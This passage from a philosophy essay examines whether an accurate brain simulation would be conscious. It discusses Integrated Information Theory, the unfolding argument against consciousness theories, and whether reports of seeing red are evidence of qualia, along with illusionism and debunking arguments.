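The result about the computer is a calculation within IIT, so it can't be evidence that IIT is true. That evidence has to come from people. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, but it doesn't seem to be essential for consciousness. IIT's supporters explain this by pointing out that the cerebellum is divided into many separate modules, in which signals mostly travel one way. People tend to lose consciousness in deep sleep, when slow waves repeatedly interrupt the signals between neurons, and in some seizures, when so many neurons fire together that the brain has few different states available.

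IIT also inspired a clinical test that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures how complex the electrical response is. According to Marshall and colleagues, it is among the most accurate ways of telling whether a patient is conscious. But the test doesn't measure Φ, which is practical to calculate exactly only for very small networks because the number of subsets and cuts grows so fast with size. Albantakis notes that some researchers distinguish "weak" IIT, which links consciousness to measures of this kind, from "strong" IIT, which identifies an experience with a complex's causal structure. The clinical evidence mainly supports the weak version, but only the strong version implies anything definite about computers.

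A computational functionalist can explain the same findings. Deep sleep interferes with the brain's computations as well as with its integration, and losing the cerebellum may leave the relevant computations intact. In people, the computation and the physical wiring usually change together. An accurate simulation on an ordinary computer keeps the computation without the wiring, so the two theories disagree about whether it is conscious, and nobody can check which is right.

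The best-known objection to IIT concerns systems that do very little. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson recalls his argument that, under IIT, a large enough version of a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi's reply, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, accepted that a large grid of simple units could be conscious. He is entitled to accept this, because our intuitions about grids are no better than our intuitions about water pipes. But supporters of IIT then can't argue against functionalism by calling conscious pipes or conscious nations absurd.

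### What "I see red" proves

If a person and an accurate simulation of that person's brain receive the same visual signals from a red apple, both will report seeing red. They will agree about how vivid it is, and if the person is inclined to philosophy, both may add that no description of neurons could capture the colour. Functionalists expect the simulation to say these things because it has the experience, while Searle and supporters of IIT expect it to say them without having the experience.

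By the Bayesian reasoning used earlier for causal holism, the simulation's words are then no evidence about whether it has qualia. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it has qualia, and a 99 per cent chance that it will report seeing red whether it has them or not. The odds that it has qualia are 3 to 7 before the report, and multiplying them by 0.99 ÷ 0.99 leaves them at 3 to 7. A thousand more reports wouldn't change the odds either, since each one multiplies them by 1.

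A report can be better evidence when nobody copied the machine from a person. Suppose engineers built a machine with no model of human brains and no access to anything people have said about experience, and it began to complain that it couldn't describe what red is like. The numbers in the second row are invented:

| Who reports seeing red | Chance of the report with qualia | Chance without qualia | Probability of qualia afterwards |
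|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate simulation of a person | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30% |
| A machine that copied nothing from people | 0.2 | 0.02 | 81% |

The second machine's report is evidence that it has qualia only to someone who thinks that machines that feel nothing rarely talk this way, and a supporter of IIT may not think so. But if the simulation of a person is accurate, we know in advance that it will say it sees red because the person would.

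We normally accept what other people tell us about their experiences, partly because their brains are like ours. We can then learn from a person's report *which* experience they are having, for example whether a patient sees one light or two. We could learn the same from the simulation's report if we already knew that it had experiences and that they matched its words.

### Unfolding the loops

Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that the same problem affects experiments on people. They directed this "unfolding argument" against IIT and other theories in which consciousness requires a particular causal structure.

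Suppose the two-unit loop again starts with A on and B off, and runs for three steps. Someone could instead build four pairs of units in a row, where each unit after the first pair copies the opposite unit in the pair before it. Read in order, the pairs have the same states that the loop went through: on–off, off–on, on–off, off–on. But no signal returns to an earlier pair, so the row is feed-forward and its φ is 0.

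In principle, one could unfold a brain in the same way, with new copies of the neurons for every step. At one step per millisecond, unfolding one second of activity would take about a thousand copies of the whole brain. The unfolded brain would respond to every input within that second just as the original did, including by saying "I see red". *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that this is awkward for IIT because the theory assigns consciousness to the original brain and none to the unfolded one, but an experimenter who can observe only inputs and outputs can't tell them apart.

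If the experimenter trusts the reports, the unfolded brain's report contradicts IIT. If the experimenter distrusts them, it is unclear how reports could support IIT.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel made the argument more general in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). An experimenter testing a theory of consciousness compares the theory's prediction, derived from data about how the system works inside, with an inference about what the system is experiencing, usually based on its reports. Suppose we can substitute another system that gives the same reports but works differently, so that the theory's prediction changes. The inference stays the same, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong.

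If a theory's predictions depend only on reports, no substitution of this kind is possible. But prediction and inference can then never disagree, so the experiment doesn't test anything. Behaviourism about consciousness would have this problem.

*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) offers a proof that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. But *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories face the same dilemma, because one can replace a program with the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If a theory's prediction changes, the substitution counts against the theory. If it can't change, the details of the original program never mattered to the prediction.

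A functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters seems to be in the same position as a supporter of IIT, because a huge table of responses would give the same reports as a simulated brain without using the brain's algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish several levels, and reports alone can't show that experience depends on any level more detailed than behaviour.

### The first-person defence

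Albantakis replies that reports are trustworthy only if those who make them can compare what they say with what they experience, as healthy adults can. The unfolding argument leaves out this condition, and nobody has validated the reports of an unfolded brain in this way. Albantakis therefore proposes that scientists test theories on healthy adults and then use the theory with the best record to judge other systems.

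This is a good answer to the charge that IIT is untestable. Physicists also test theories where they can measure things and then apply them where they can't, such as inside stars. IIT makes predictions about people that could turn out to be false, for instance that consciousness depends mainly on areas at the back of the cortex. Researchers can test these predictions without unfolding a brain.

Testing IIT on healthy adults is a weaker answer to the question about simulations, because it can favour IIT over a functionalist theory only where the two predict different experiences in such people. They may differ about silent neurons. According to IIT, a neuron that could fire but doesn't still contributes to an experience, whereas one that cannot fire doesn't. So if researchers disabled some cells that were going to stay silent anyway, the person's experience should change.

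But if those cells were going to stay silent, disabling them doesn't change what any other cell does, at least until one of them would have fired. Until then, the mouth muscles receive the same signals and the person gives the same report. The person could report a difference only after the disabled cells had begun to affect the activity of others, and by then a functionalist would expect a difference too. This is the unfolding problem again, in a healthy adult. Researchers can still test the prediction less directly, for example by checking whether IIT correctly explains how the experience of space is organised, but the most direct test seems impossible.

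Supporters of IIT must also accept something like Chalmers's dancing qualia, because IIT implies that switching from part of your visual cortex to an ordinary computer could change your experience without changing your reports.

### If the parts explain our beliefs about qualia

The simulation's reports are weak evidence that it has qualia, but what they suggest about us may be more troubling. Suppose researchers trace every step by which a simulated philosopher comes to write that no physical description captures what red is like. They find cells exciting other cells according to laws learned from small pieces of tissue. If the simulation is accurate, the same processes moved the real philosopher's hand, and we can explain that movement without mentioning qualia.

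Chalmers discussed this worry in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018). The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem. Saying and believing things are among the functions of a brain, so the meta-problem looks like one that ordinary neuroscience could solve. One can then argue roughly as follows:

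1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about qualia that is independent of qualia.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about qualia are not justified.

This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 °C. The room may well be at 20 °C, but the reading is no reason to think so, because it would have been the same at any other temperature. If neurons would have produced our belief in qualia whether or not qualia existed, that belief likewise seems to be no reason to think they exist.

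An accurate bottom-up simulation would support the first premise, since it would show that the laws of the parts are enough to produce everything we say about qualia. But it can't establish the premise on its own, because an explanation that mentions only neurons is independent of qualia only if qualia are something other than what the neurons are doing.

Illusionists accept the conclusion. In their view, qualia as philosophers usually describe them don't exist, but our brains make us believe they do. The philosopher Keith Frankish gave the view its current name, and Daniel Dennett defended a version of it for decades. Illusionists still have to explain the illusion, and an explanation might start with the brain's limited access to its own processing. When you recognise red, the parts of the brain that control speech receive the result but not the details of how the visual system reached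 it. You can tell red from green instantly but can't say how, so redness seems to be a simple quality you just encounter.

A simulation would be ideal for testing this sketch, because researchers could give the simulated speech areas more information about the visual system and see whether the simulated person stopped finding colour mysterious. If so, illusionists would have identified a cause of our puzzlement, but realists could accept that cause and still think there was something to be puzzled about.

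The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain still hurts. Searle argued that for consciousness, the appearance *is* the reality, so it makes no sense to say that we only seem to have it. Illusionists answer that "seeming" means judging or being disposed to judge, which a brain can do without qualia. This answer is consistent, but many people can't believe it when they are in pain. Chalmers takes illusionism seriously and thinks materialists should find it attractive, but he doesn't accept it.

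A realist such as Chalmers can reject the second premise. On this view, a person who sees red is directly aware of the redness, and their evidence is that awareness, not their own report or a signal from qualia to the speech areas. In Bayesian terms, the report has a probability of 0.99 with or without qualia, but the experience of red has a probability of zero without them. So the person can be certain of their own qualia, although an observer who hears only the report learns nothing about whether they have any.

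A physical duplicate without qualia, if there could be one, would insist as firmly as we do that it was directly aware of them. Chalmers can say that the duplicate is mistaken and that we have evidence it lacks, but we would be just as convinced without that evidence. A law connecting brain organisation with experience would make our conviction reliable, since whatever produced the belief would also produce the experience. But someone who already doubts qualia has no reason to accept the law, because we would still need our experience as evidence for it.

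Other realists reject the first premise. If experience consists in certain brain activity, an explanation that includes the activity already includes the experience. Similarly, water is still liquid even though chemists can explain why it flows without using the word "liquidity". For a functionalist of this kind, the debunking argument succeeds only against qualia that are something beyond this activity, and the simulation helps to show that we don't need to posit them. But the functionalist still has to explain why the activity is felt or, like the illusionist, explain why something seems left to explain when nothing is.

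Searle would also reject the first premise. On his view, neurons and pain can both explain a cry of pain, just as molecules and solidity can both explain what a piston does. But this answer depends on the comparison with solidity, which is hard to use for someone who denies that pain is simply what the neurons do.

Searle's view of simulations makes the problem worse. An accurate simulation of him would produce an article arguing that computers understand nothing, and on his view it would do so without understanding or feeling anything. Its words would come from a pattern of events that matches the one in his brain. If that pattern is enough to produce the article in the computer, it is hard to see what his consciousness added when he wrote the original. It is possible, as Searle could argue, that brains and computers produce the same words in different ways, just as petrol and electric engines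 both turn wheels. But the simulation represents his neurons step by step, so consciousness could help produce the words in his brain only by being what the neurons do there.

Supporters of IIT give a more radical answer. *Only what exists can cause* distinguishes causing something from making it predictable. If two identical rows of dominoes start falling together, each domino that falls in one row lets you predict the next fall in both rows, but causes only the next fall in its own. According to the paper, neurons likewise let us predict what a person will say, but the conscious whole they form causes it. The paper even maintains that when such a whole exists, the neurons in it do not *also* exist.

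If this is right, the explanation in terms of neurons isn't the real causal explanation, so the first premise is false. The domino example alone doesn't show that it's right, because the domino in the other row isn't connected to the next fall, whereas a neuron is connected to the cells it excites. IIT also implies that the computer produces the same sentences about qualia without any conscious whole to cause them. IIT's supporters can say that only the person's sentences come from experience, but they have to give up the natural idea that only something with qualia would talk about them in such detail.
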